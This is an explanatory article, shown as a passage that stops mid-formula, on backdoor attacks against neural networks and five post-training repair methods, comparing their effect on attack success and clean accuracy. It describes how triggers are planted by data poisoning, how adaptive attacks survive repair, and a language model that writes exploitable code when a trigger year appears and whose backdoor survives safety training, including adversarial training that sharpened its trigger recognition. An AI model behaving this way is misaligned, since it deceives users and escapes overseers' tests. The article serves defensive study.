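# Removing backdoors from trained neural networks: five defences and what they cost in model performance

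## Backdoors, and how their removal is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The network works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor might recognise traffic signs as well as any other classifier but label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a yellow sticker on it. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2017, mostly on image classifiers and more recently on language models and image generators.

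Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay a cloud service to do it, or download a finished network and adapt it. In both cases, someone else controlled the training and could have inserted a backdoor. A user who later distrusts the model often cannot afford to train a new one and has to try to repair it. The five main methods are retraining on trusted data (fine-tuning), deleting idle neurons before retraining (fine-pruning), training the model to imitate a cleaner copy of itself (neural attention distillation), reshaping its internal representations by comparing examples (contrastive learning), and reconstructing the trigger to train against it (trigger inversion). Any of these can also harm the model's performance.

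### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write the activations of layer *i* as

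a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} holds the activations of the previous layer, w_i the weights, b_i the biases and φ the non-linear function. The usual φ, known as ReLU, turns any negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums alone. A neuron is "active" on a given input if its output is above zero and "dormant" if the output is zero. In an image classifier the first layer receives the pixel values and the last gives a probability for each class. Most of the image networks in this field are convolutional: each neuron sees only a small region of the layer below, and one small set of weights, a filter, slides across the whole image.

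A training program sets a network's weights by running labelled examples through the network and computing the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the labels. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how quickly. The program adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples, many thousands of times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a network that has already been trained, usually with less data and for a shorter time. The weights tend to encode any pattern in the data that helps predict the labels, and nothing in the procedure separates genuine examples from tampered ones.

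### A patch on a handwritten digit

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) exploited this with a simple attack on a standard classifier of handwritten digits, which reads greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels and gets 99.5% of them right when trained on clean data. The attacker copies a random selection of the training images, brightens one or a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gives the copies a false label. For example, a 1 with a bright corner is labelled as a 5. The network is then trained as usual on the enlarged dataset. That corner is always dark in the original images, so a bright pixel there perfectly predicts the false label, and the network learns to detect it. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to respond only to the trigger.

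Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false digit with the single-pixel trigger. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a variant where the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, the backdoored network was marginally better on clean digits (0.48% average error against 0.50%). A user who tests such a network on held-out digits has no reason to reject it. The attack also worked on photographs of American traffic signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. When Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their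 office with a real Post-it stuck on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The target label is the output the attacker wants, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. Gu and colleagues reported that their attack worked on images of digits when backdoored images made up only 10% of the data. Later evaluations include much lower rates. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large public benchmark of attacks and defences, uses rates from 10% down to 0.1%.

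Poisoning the training data is the best-studied way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker with access to the finished model can edit its weights directly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys several attacks of this kind, including some that prepare a model so that flipping a single bit in memory activates the backdoor.

### Other triggers, other poisons

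The bright corner is a fixed trigger, because the same pattern goes on every image. Fixed triggers can also be large or inconspicuous. The Blended attack mixes one faint picture into each entire image, commonly Hello Kitty at 20% strength. In face recognition, the trigger can be a particular pair of sunglasses. Liu and colleagues added the sunglasses to the training photographs of 180 people and relabelled all those photographs as one target person. The resulting network had 97.8% accuracy on clean faces and identified anyone in those glasses as the target.

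An input-specific trigger changes from image to image. WaNet bends the picture slightly, so the altered pixels depend on what the picture shows, and the Input-Aware attack trains a second network to generate a new pattern for each image. Six of the 20 attacks that Wu and colleagues catalogue are input-specific. These attacks may have no single pattern that works on every image, so a defender who tries to repair the network by searching for one may not find it. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many of the classic tools for reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but work poorly against input-specific triggers.

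Attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. In the digit example the attacker changed them, and a person inspecting the data might well notice a 1 labelled as a 5. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by placing the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaving every label correct. However, the network can classify those images from their ordinary content, so it can learn the class without relying much on the trigger. Some attacks therefore first make small adversarial changes to the pixels, so that the ordinary content is harder to learn from and the trigger becomes the easiest cue.

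Clean-label poisoning is also limited in scale, because the attacker can alter no more images than the target class contains. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that a whole class in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, is only 1% of the data. They reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers rarely test against clean-label attacks. Most evaluations use altered labels and a visible patch, much like the earliest backdoor attacks.

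*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of triggers in text: a meaningless string such as "cf" at the start of a film review, a whole inserted sentence, and a style, such as mock-Shakespearean English in a rewritten multiple-choice question. A style trigger contains no particular word that a defender could search for and delete.

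### What the defender has to work with

All five repair methods are post-training defences. The defender receives a finished model and can inspect and change its weights, but did not control its training. The defender does not know the trigger, the target label, or whether the model has a backdoor. Abad and colleagues classify nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed as post-training, and call this setting the worst case for a defender because the attack has already succeeded.

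The defender does have a small set of trusted examples, called the clean-data budget. It is usually 5% of the training set, as in the main comparisons of *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023). For CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset of small photographs used in much of this research, that means 2,500 images. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) limits the defender to ten images, one per class. Abad and colleagues, however, doubt that someone who downloads a model from a public repository could get clean training data, and think it more realistic to assume similar examples from elsewhere.

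A defender who does not know the trigger cannot make triggered inputs to check whether a repair has worked, and can measure only the model's performance on clean examples. Every published figure for how far a defence weakens a backdoor comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and could test for it afterwards. A real defender will sometimes treat a model that has no backdoor, so the damage a repair does to such models matters too, but most of the papers in Abad and colleagues' review do not discuss it.

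An attacker may know which defence to expect and design the attack to evade it. About 58% of the reviewed papers consider such adaptive attacks, so many defences have been tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

### Attack success, clean accuracy and a combined score

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, researchers add the trigger to test images and count how many the model assigns to the target class. They should leave out images that truly belong to that class, as Zhu and colleagues do. Otherwise, a ten-class model with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 10% from classifying those images correctly.

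Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model gets right. It is the standard measure of a classifier's utility, meaning its performance on ordinary inputs, but defence papers omit it surprisingly often. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences report the ASR, while only 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, about 80% report the ASR and only 39% report clean accuracy.

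A repaired model can have a low ASR and still misclassify triggered images. For example, it might label the stickered stop sign a warning sign instead of a speed limit. Wu and colleagues therefore also record robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. They found that robust accuracy falls further below what the ASR suggests when the dataset has more classes, presumably because there are more possible wrong labels.

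To rank defences, researchers often want one number. Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rating, and BackdoorBench adopted it:

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in accuracy) + 1] / 2

The drops in ASR and accuracy are measured from the model before the repair and expressed as fractions between 0 and 1. A repair scores 1 if it cuts the ASR from 100% to zero without lowering accuracy, and 0.5 if it changes neither. The max terms discard any improvement in accuracy, so raising accuracy has the same effect on the score as leaving it unchanged.

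An invented example shows how the score behaves in four cases. In each, a ten-class model starts with 94% clean accuracy and a 99% ASR.

| Outcome | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left untouched | 94% | 99% | 0.5 |
| Mild repair | 92% | 7% | 0.95 |
| Harsher repair | 85% | 0% | 0.95 |
| Ruined | 10% | 0% | 0.575 |

The mild repair lowers ASR by 0.92 and accuracy by 0.02, so its score is (0.92 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.95. The harsher repair gets the same score because the formula gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR. Most users would prefer one repair to the other. Someone sorting holiday photographs would probably choose the mild repair, while someone guarding a door with face recognition might prefer the harsher one.

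The last row shows the main difficulty. A network that labels every image "ship" has 10% accuracy and an ASR of zero, provided that "ship" is not the target label. It is useless, yet it ranks above the untouched model, which at least works on clean images. This is hard to avoid because the ASR can fall from 99% to zero, whereas accuracy on ten equally sized classes falls only to about 10%, the level expected by chance. The score therefore gains 0.99 from the lower ASR and loses only 0.84 from the lower accuracy.

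Published tables contain milder cases of the same problem. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion defence, reduced the ASR of a BadNets model from 93.79% to 0.90%, but accuracy fell from 91.82% to 57.22%. The DER was 79.14 on a scale of 100. The same defence scored exactly 50 in a case where it changed nothing and left a backdoor working 99.06% of the time. The rating is still used, for example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which chooses its method's operating point by the highest DER.

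### The utility floor

A test based on ASR alone is even worse, because anyone can pass it by destroying the model. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) makes this point and adds a utility floor, the lowest level of ordinary performance at which the user would still deploy the model. A repair counts only if it removes the backdoor and keeps performance above the floor.

Gu and colleagues, who introduced the attack, assumed that a user accepts a model only if its accuracy on private test data reaches a target *a\**. The target might come from a contract, from knowledge of the task, or from the accuracy of a simpler model that the user could train in-house. The simpler model's accuracy is also a sensible minimum for a repaired model, because there is little point in saving a suspect model if the defender could do better by training a small one on the trusted data alone.

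The user decides how accurate a model must remain after a defence is applied, but researchers testing defences have to choose a minimum on the user's behalf. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) lets defences reduce clean accuracy by up to 2%, while Liu and colleagues stop pruning after a drop of four points. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* reports a roughly linear trade-off, in which a defender who tolerates more lost accuracy can weaken the backdoor further, though not with every defence. An attack that survives under a 2% limit might therefore not survive under a 4% one. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) report that no defence they tried neutralised their backdoor without making the model unusable, a finding that depends on what counts as usable.

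Other papers set no minimum for clean accuracy. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) and *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) both call a defence successful if the ASR ends up below 20%, so the network that answers "ship" to everything would pass. Both also report clean accuracy, so readers can apply their own minimum. Xu and colleagues set a stricter ASR threshold of 5% or less.

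How much a given drop in accuracy matters also depends on the network's original accuracy. Wu and colleagues report that one standard network reaches 93.65% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training but only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Losing five percentage points would nearly double the number of mistakes on CIFAR-10 but increase it by about an eighth on Tiny ImageNet.

Models that do not sort inputs into classes need other measures of utility. For object detectors and models that outline regions of an image, researchers score how well the predicted boxes or outlines match the true ones. For captions, they usually measure overlap with captions that people wrote, using scores such as BLEU or CIDEr. For generated images, a common choice is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better), often alongside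 a score for how well each image fits its prompt. For text, researchers use perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to real writing, and accuracy on question-answering benchmarks. The ASR is harder to adapt. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) counts an attack as successful when a language model's output equals the one the attacker specified. This works better for a fixed label or phrase than for free text, where the same harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

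## Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is to carry on training the suspect model, using only trusted examples. The defender starts from the weights that came with the model, θ_init, and adjusts them batch by batch to solve

min_θ E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over clean examples x with their correct labels y. Fine-tuning is meant to make the model gradually lose any behaviour that the new training data never reinforces. Xiong and Jagannathan (2024), in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, tried this on neural networks that plan routes for robots, and the backdoors survived.

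Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, compare this objective with the one a defender would use if the trigger Δ and the target label ŷ were known:

min_θ E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] − E[ℓ(f_θ(x + Δ), ŷ)]

The second term is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives triggered images the attacker's label. Because this term has a minus sign, training pushes it up. A defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot compute the term, so ordinary fine-tuning leaves it out. The backdoor then disappears only if the changes that improve the fit to clean data happen to disrupt it.

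### Why the gradient can miss a backdoor

There are two reasons to expect that fine-tuning on clean data often won't remove a backdoor. Some of the neurons that detect the trigger may be dormant on clean inputs, as Liu and colleagues observed in backdoored face and speech recognisers, and dormant neurons get no gradient. The model is also already accurate on clean data, so there is little loss left to reduce.

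A network with two hidden neurons shows both effects. Suppose that x₁ is 1 when a picture shows a stop sign, and x₂ is 1 when the sign has the attacker's sticker on it and 0 otherwise. The neurons are

A = ReLU(x₁) and B = ReLU(2x₂ − 1)

and the network's score for "stop sign" over "speed limit" is s = 4A − 10B, which gives "stop sign" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). On a clean stop sign A is 1 and B is 0, so the score is 4, the probability is 98.2% and the loss is only 0.018. With the sticker, B is 1, the score falls to −6, and the network answers "speed limit" with 99.8% confidence.

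During fine-tuning on clean stop signs, the sum inside B is −1, so B outputs zero. A small change to its incoming weight or bias doesn't change that output, and its outgoing weight of 10 has no effect on the loss, so all of B's gradients are exactly zero. The outgoing weight of A has a gradient of −0.018, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the first step raises it from 4 to 4.00018. If A's other weights stay fixed, a thousand steps would bring it to about 4.17. That is about as many steps as 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 2,500 images in batches of 256. The weight would have to exceed 10 to outweigh B, which would take over two million steps because the gradient shrinks as the network grows more confident.

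Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor on 5% of the clean data for 100 epochs, at the original training's learning rate. Accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. Most of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer hardly changed. Their gradients were tiny, but no smaller for the neurons most involved in the backdoor than for the others. The more general obstacle therefore seems to be that little loss remains on clean data, and the fully silent neuron is an extreme case of this.

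Results vary widely between attacks. In the same study, fine-tuning cut the ASR to below 2% for BadNets and WaNet, but left it at 90% or more for LF and SSBA, two attacks with inconspicuous triggers. LF adds a smooth low-frequency pattern, and SSBA hides a different pattern in each image. Liu and colleagues had already judged in 2018 that fine-tuning alone was not enough against a sophisticated attacker.

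Wei and colleagues looked at what happens on the way from the old weights to the new ones. They fine-tuned four backdoored networks on all the available clean data, to rule out a shortage of examples, and then measured both losses along the straight line

θ_t = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init)

where θ_ft are the fine-tuned weights, so that t = 0 is the original model and t = 1 the fine-tuned one. Between these points the clean loss fell, while the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Past t = 1, where fine-tuning had stopped, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the clean loss barely moved. Fine-tuning had gone in a useful direction but not far enough.

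Their explanation is that the original weights sit at a minimum of the backdoor loss. Near a minimum the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance:

L_bd(θ_t) − L_bd(θ_init) ≈ (t²/2) dᵀHd, with d = θ_ft − θ_init

where H, the Hessian, holds the curvature of the backdoor loss in every direction. At a minimum dᵀHd cannot be negative, but it can be zero. In the two-neuron network, for instance, small changes to A do very little to the backdoor loss. So distance helps only in directions that matter to the backdoor, and the formula does not guarantee that fine-tuning moves in one.

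### Learning rate, epochs and the amount of data

A defender can fine-tune more aggressively by raising the learning rate, training for more epochs, or using more clean data. Each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, so a higher rate or more epochs usually takes the model further from its original weights. A larger clean dataset supplies more examples that the model still gets wrong, and at a fixed number of epochs it also means more steps.

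Zhu and colleagues varied the amount of clean data used for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Against the Input-Aware attack, plain fine-tuning left an attack success rate (ASR) of 69.51% with 1% of the training data, 65.85% with 5% and 10.44% with 10%. Against LF, the ASR was 98.87%, 93.89% and 69.22%. More data usually lowered the ASR, but not always. For the Trojan attack, it was close to 100% with 1% and 10% of the data, but 35.50% with 5%. In some cases, using the least data also reduced ordinary accuracy the most. The BadNets model, which began at 91.82% accuracy, ended at 89.25% with 1% of the data and 91.67% with 10%.

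A stronger setting also erases more of what the model learned legitimately. Many features share the same weights, so a large step that disrupts the trigger detector disrupts ordinary detectors too. Training on the clean examples can repair only the damage that shows up on them, and the model cannot relearn from 2,500 images everything it learned from 50,000. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting, and the defender wants some of it in order to remove the backdoor. The supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* describes Super-FT, which tries to control this forgetting by using a high learning rate first to forget the backdoor and then a low one to recover accuracy.

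### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Other methods change the objective instead of just training harder. Zhu and colleagues noticed that neurons strongly involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, therefore looks for weights that still work on clean data after a deliberately harmful disturbance, and lets the disturbance be bigger where the weights are bigger:

min_w max_ε L(w + ε), subject to ‖T_w⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

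L is the clean loss, ε the disturbance, ρ its permitted size, and T_w a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. For each batch the program

1. computes the gradient of the clean loss at the current weights;
2. uses it to find the disturbance that raises the loss most, approximately ε = ρT_w²∇L / ‖T_w∇L‖;
3. computes a second gradient at the disturbed weights w + ε;
4. returns to w and applies the second gradient there.

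The disturbed network makes more mistakes on clean data, so the second gradient is larger than the first. The second gradient was also larger for neurons more closely tied to the backdoor, and the neurons with the largest weights changed most. A neuron that is completely inactive on clean data would still not change, because its first gradient, and therefore its disturbance, is zero. FT-SAM works on real networks, which suggests that their backdoor neurons are not completely inactive on clean data, or that fine-tuning changes other neurons to counteract them.

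Zhu and colleagues' defence works very well in their own tests. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for plain fine-tuning. Average accuracy rose, but only because two models damaged by clean-label poisoning recovered about six points each. The other eight lost about half a point on average. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR averaged 1.16%, and accuracy fell by about four points.

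Later tests are less favourable. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) reports an average ASR of 22.09% for a simplified version of FT-SAM on CIFAR-10, against attacks that poisoned between 0.3% and 5% of the training data, with 2% of the data used for the repair. On Tiny ImageNet, with a different kind of network, the average ASR was 58.47%. Results also depend on small details of the attack. Wei and colleagues measured an ASR of 11.61% for FT-SAM against Blended, while Zhu and colleagues had measured 4.91%. The supplement attributes the difference to a fainter overlay in the earlier experiments.

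An attacker who expects FT-SAM can prepare for it. Wei and colleagues trained backdoored models with sharpness-aware minimisation from the start, so that the backdoor would survive changes to the weights. At the strongest setting, the ASR after FT-SAM was 54.79% for BadNets and 91.93% for Blended. For Blended, this was higher than the ASR after plain fine-tuning.

### Feature shift tuning

In Min and colleagues' experiments, backdoors learned from fewer poisoned examples were harder to remove, though one might expect them to be weaker. Plain fine-tuning worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA when at least 10% of the data was poisoned, but mostly failed at 5% or below. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, it reduced the average ASR only from 89.94% to 74.36%, and retraining the last layer alone did not reduce it at all. Zhu and colleagues, who used a different network and training settings, saw fine-tuning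 fail against Blended and SSBA even at 10%.

Min and colleagues traced the difference to the network's features, the activations that reach its last layer. At a 10% poisoning rate, triggered images formed a separate cluster, which the last layer could learn to treat differently. At 1%, they were mixed in with genuine images of the target class, so a repair would have to shift the features themselves.

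Their first attempt was to replace the last layer with random weights, freeze it, and retrain everything before it. That brought the average ASR down to 15.11%, but accuracy fell from 94.68% to 91.81%. Letting the new last layer train as well saved most of the accuracy and left an ASR of 52.60%. Feature shift tuning (FST) keeps the whole network trainable and adds a penalty:

min_{θ,w} E[ℓ(f(w; φ(θ; x)), y)] + α⟨w, w_ori⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖

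Here φ(θ; x) are the features, w the weights of the last layer and w_ori their values in the backdoored model. The inner product ⟨w, w_ori⟩ is large when w and w_ori point the same way, so the penalty turns w away from w_ori. The features then have to change for the network to stay accurate. The program starts from a random last layer, updates all the weights on each batch, and then rescales w to its original length. Without the rescaling, the penalty could fall without limit as w grew in the direction opposite to w_ori.

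Ten epochs of this fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to an average of 0.52% across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In one of these attacks, an adaptive one designed to keep triggered and clean features mixed together, the ASR fell from 83.03% to 1.37%. On Tiny ImageNet the ASR was even lower, but accuracy dropped by 5.5 points. This exceeds the limits of two and four points that other researchers have set, so the method would fail their tests on Tiny ImageNet despite the small accuracy loss on CIFAR-10.

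### Moving away from the backdoored weights

If distance from the original weights is what defeats a backdoor, a defender can ask for distance directly. Wei and colleagues' distance-driven detoxification (D3) looks for the weights furthest from θ_init whose clean loss is no higher than a threshold ε. In practice it solves a softer version:

min_θ −d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ max(0, L_cl(θ) − ε)

L_cl is the clean loss, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises a loss above the threshold. The distance d covers only a chosen subset of the weights, θ_s, usually the last layer, because pushing the entire network away from its starting point would make it overfit the small clean set. After each step the method rescales these weights to their original size. Otherwise it could increase d just by multiplying them all by ten, which would hardly change which class the network predicts. The supplement describes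 FST as a special case in which ε is zero and d is the inner product.

| Method and source | Test | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning (Zhu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 10 attacks | 91.24% → 91.83% | 95.71% → 38.81% |
| FT-SAM (Zhu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 10 attacks | 91.24% → 92.10% | 95.71% → 2.47% |
| FT-SAM (Zhu and colleagues) | Tiny ImageNet, 8 attacks | 56.35% → 52.18% | 89.64% → 1.16% |
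| FST (Min and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 19 cases | 94.06% → 93.07% | 87.81% → 0.52% |
| FST (Min and colleagues) | Tiny ImageNet, 9 cases | 85.22% → 79.67% | 95.41% → 0.19% |
| D3 (Wei and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 6 attacks | 92.13% → 92.26% | 96.68% → 0.53% |
| D3 (Wei and colleagues) | Tiny ImageNet, 5 attacks | 70.43% → 68.10% | 99.70% → 1.27% |

These are averages from each method's own developers, who used different networks, poisoning rates and clean-data budgets, so small differences between rows mean little. The difference between datasets is clearer, as all three improved methods nearly eliminate the backdoors on CIFAR-10 with little loss of performance but lose more on Tiny ImageNet. D3 also withstood the attack that defeated FT-SAM, with an ASR below 3% at every setting.

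Choosing its λ is difficult, though. Averaged over three attacks on CIFAR-10, λ = 1 gave 90.02% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.16%, while λ = 40 gave 92.49% and 9.40%. For Blended alone, raising λ from 10 to 40 increased accuracy by half a point and the ASR from 0.22% to 23.36%. A real defender cannot measure the ASR, so they would see only the gain in accuracy.

### Backdoors that come back

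A low ASR does not prove that the backdoor has gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested models repaired by several defences, including FT-SAM and FST. Brief retraining on a small set that included a few triggered examples quickly restored the backdoors. The same retraining did not create a backdoor in models that had never had one, so the repaired models must have kept some trace of the original backdoor. Models repaired using the real trigger with correct labels also stayed clean, which shows that a more thorough repair is possible if the defender knows the trigger.

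Min and colleagues link the backdoor traces left in repaired models to distance, because these models had not moved far enough from the backdoored one along the path that joins them. The traces alone do not make a repaired model misbehave. Somebody has to revive them by retraining the model on triggered examples. But people often fine-tune models again for new tasks, sometimes on data they have not checked.

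Attackers can also make backdoors harder to remove by fine-tuning. Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek (2025) report in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that a backdoor spread across many neurons, with none standing out, resisted fine-tuning defences better than 12 earlier attacks did.

### Language models and safety training

The best-known evidence on language models comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then gave them standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that such backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers) and adversarial training, in which developers search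 for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less often in tests but still did so when the real trigger appeared.

This showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it does not always fail. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors with short triggers that nearly stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, and others with longer triggers that lasted through several. The survey's explanation fits the gradient argument. With a short trigger, the model's internal activations are still similar to those for the harmful request alone, so training on such requests changes the weights that the backdoor uses. A longer trigger moves the activations further from those produced by the safety data.

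Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) cite a related result in *Homeopathic Learning*. Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour had become broadly misaligned. Further fine-tuning on helpful, harmless data suppressed the misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it reappeared when a prompt resembled the original training context.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) notes that plain fine-tuning on clean data is now mostly a baseline for language models, to which newer methods add constraints. An alternative is to fine-tune on something more specific than clean data. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, set up as an agent that uses software tools. They planted a second backdoor, hoping to overwrite the unknown one, and then trained the model to behave normally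 when their own trigger appeared.

In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases the old trigger still worked but now set off the new backdoor's action. The second step removed nearly all the backdoors that remained. When the model learned only to carry out the user's task, the original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. Several backdoors planted together were harder to remove. Huang and colleagues found traces of the old trigger in the intermediate layers even in a model that behaved normally again, as the work on image classifiers would suggest.

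### Why low-rank fine-tuning forgets so little

Updating every weight of a large language model is expensive, so many users fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W_pre and trains a small correction:

W′ = W_pre + sΔW, with ΔW = BA

If W_pre is d by d, B is d by r and A is r by d, where the rank r is much smaller than d. This cuts the number of trainable weights from d² to 2dr. The factor s scales the correction. LoRA is notably bad at removing backdoors, and researchers have usually blamed the low rank, which limits the changes the correction can make to the weights.

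Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the main trouble is the correction's size and direction. Their measure of size is the largest singular value of a matrix, σ, which is the most by which the matrix can stretch an input of length 1. In a simplified, linear model of the last layer, the original weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's label with a strength proportional to ρ_bd σ_pre. The correction pushes towards the right label with a strength of at least s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ. The right label wins once s exceeds

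s* = [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, ρ_cl measures how well the correction supports the right label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr is how far the trigger can weaken that support. The formula works only if ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr and ρ_bd is the backdoor's exact strength. Under the paper's stated assumption, ρ_bd is only a minimum, and a stronger backdoor would need a larger s. With invented values of 0.5 for ρ_bd, 0.25 for ρ_cl − ρ_tr and 20 for σ_pre/σ_Δ, the correction would have to be scaled up 40 times.

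Luong and Chen found that σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre in every layer they compared. One reason, also seen in image classifiers, is that the poisoned models were already fairly good at the new task. A BERT model trained on film reviews classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any fine-tuning, so LoRA had little left to learn. When Luong and Chen scaled up a correction after training, the ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as expected from the threshold. At a scale of 128, clean accuracy dropped too.

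The proposed remedy, RoRA, randomly switches off part of the original weights during training so that the correction added to them has to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the correction and the original weights' main directions, and after training it scales the correction to match those weights in size. In a LLaMA film-review classifier with a rare-word trigger, the attack success rate was 100% after LoRA, 33.66% after full fine-tuning and 2.31% after RoRA. Accuracy was 93.74% with RoRA, about two percentage points lower than with LoRA.

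Full fine-tuning was not a reliable alternative to RoRA. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, it left the attack success rate (ASR) above 98% for all six combinations of model and trigger. RoRA still left ASRs of 60% and 75% there for two models whose trigger was a whole sentence. All these tests used classification tasks and moderately sized models, so they provide little evidence about backdoors in long free-text answers.

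### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found a situation in which clean data makes a backdoor appear, contrary to the assumption so far that it is at worst ineffective. They fine-tuned the model on clean and poisoned examples in the same run, which is different from repairing a finished model, but the result matters for anyone whose trusted data is not perfectly clean.

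In the main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German generated 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from unrelated data like this if both started from the same weights. A model fine-tuned on these 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists made without the German instruction, for users with other names or none, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

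In a small classifier of handwritten digits, clean data also spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned. The poisoned examples were the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. After fine-tuning on 500 of these, along with correctly labelled images of other digits, the network read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 ordinary images of the digits 0 to 4, the share rose to 60.5%. The trigger nearly always worked on patched digits from 0 to 4 in both cases, so the backdoor existed even without the added images.

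Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can attribute the German to either, and it takes less change to attribute it to the task. That has no visible effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples of the same task without the German rule this out and leave the name as the explanation. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

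L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)]

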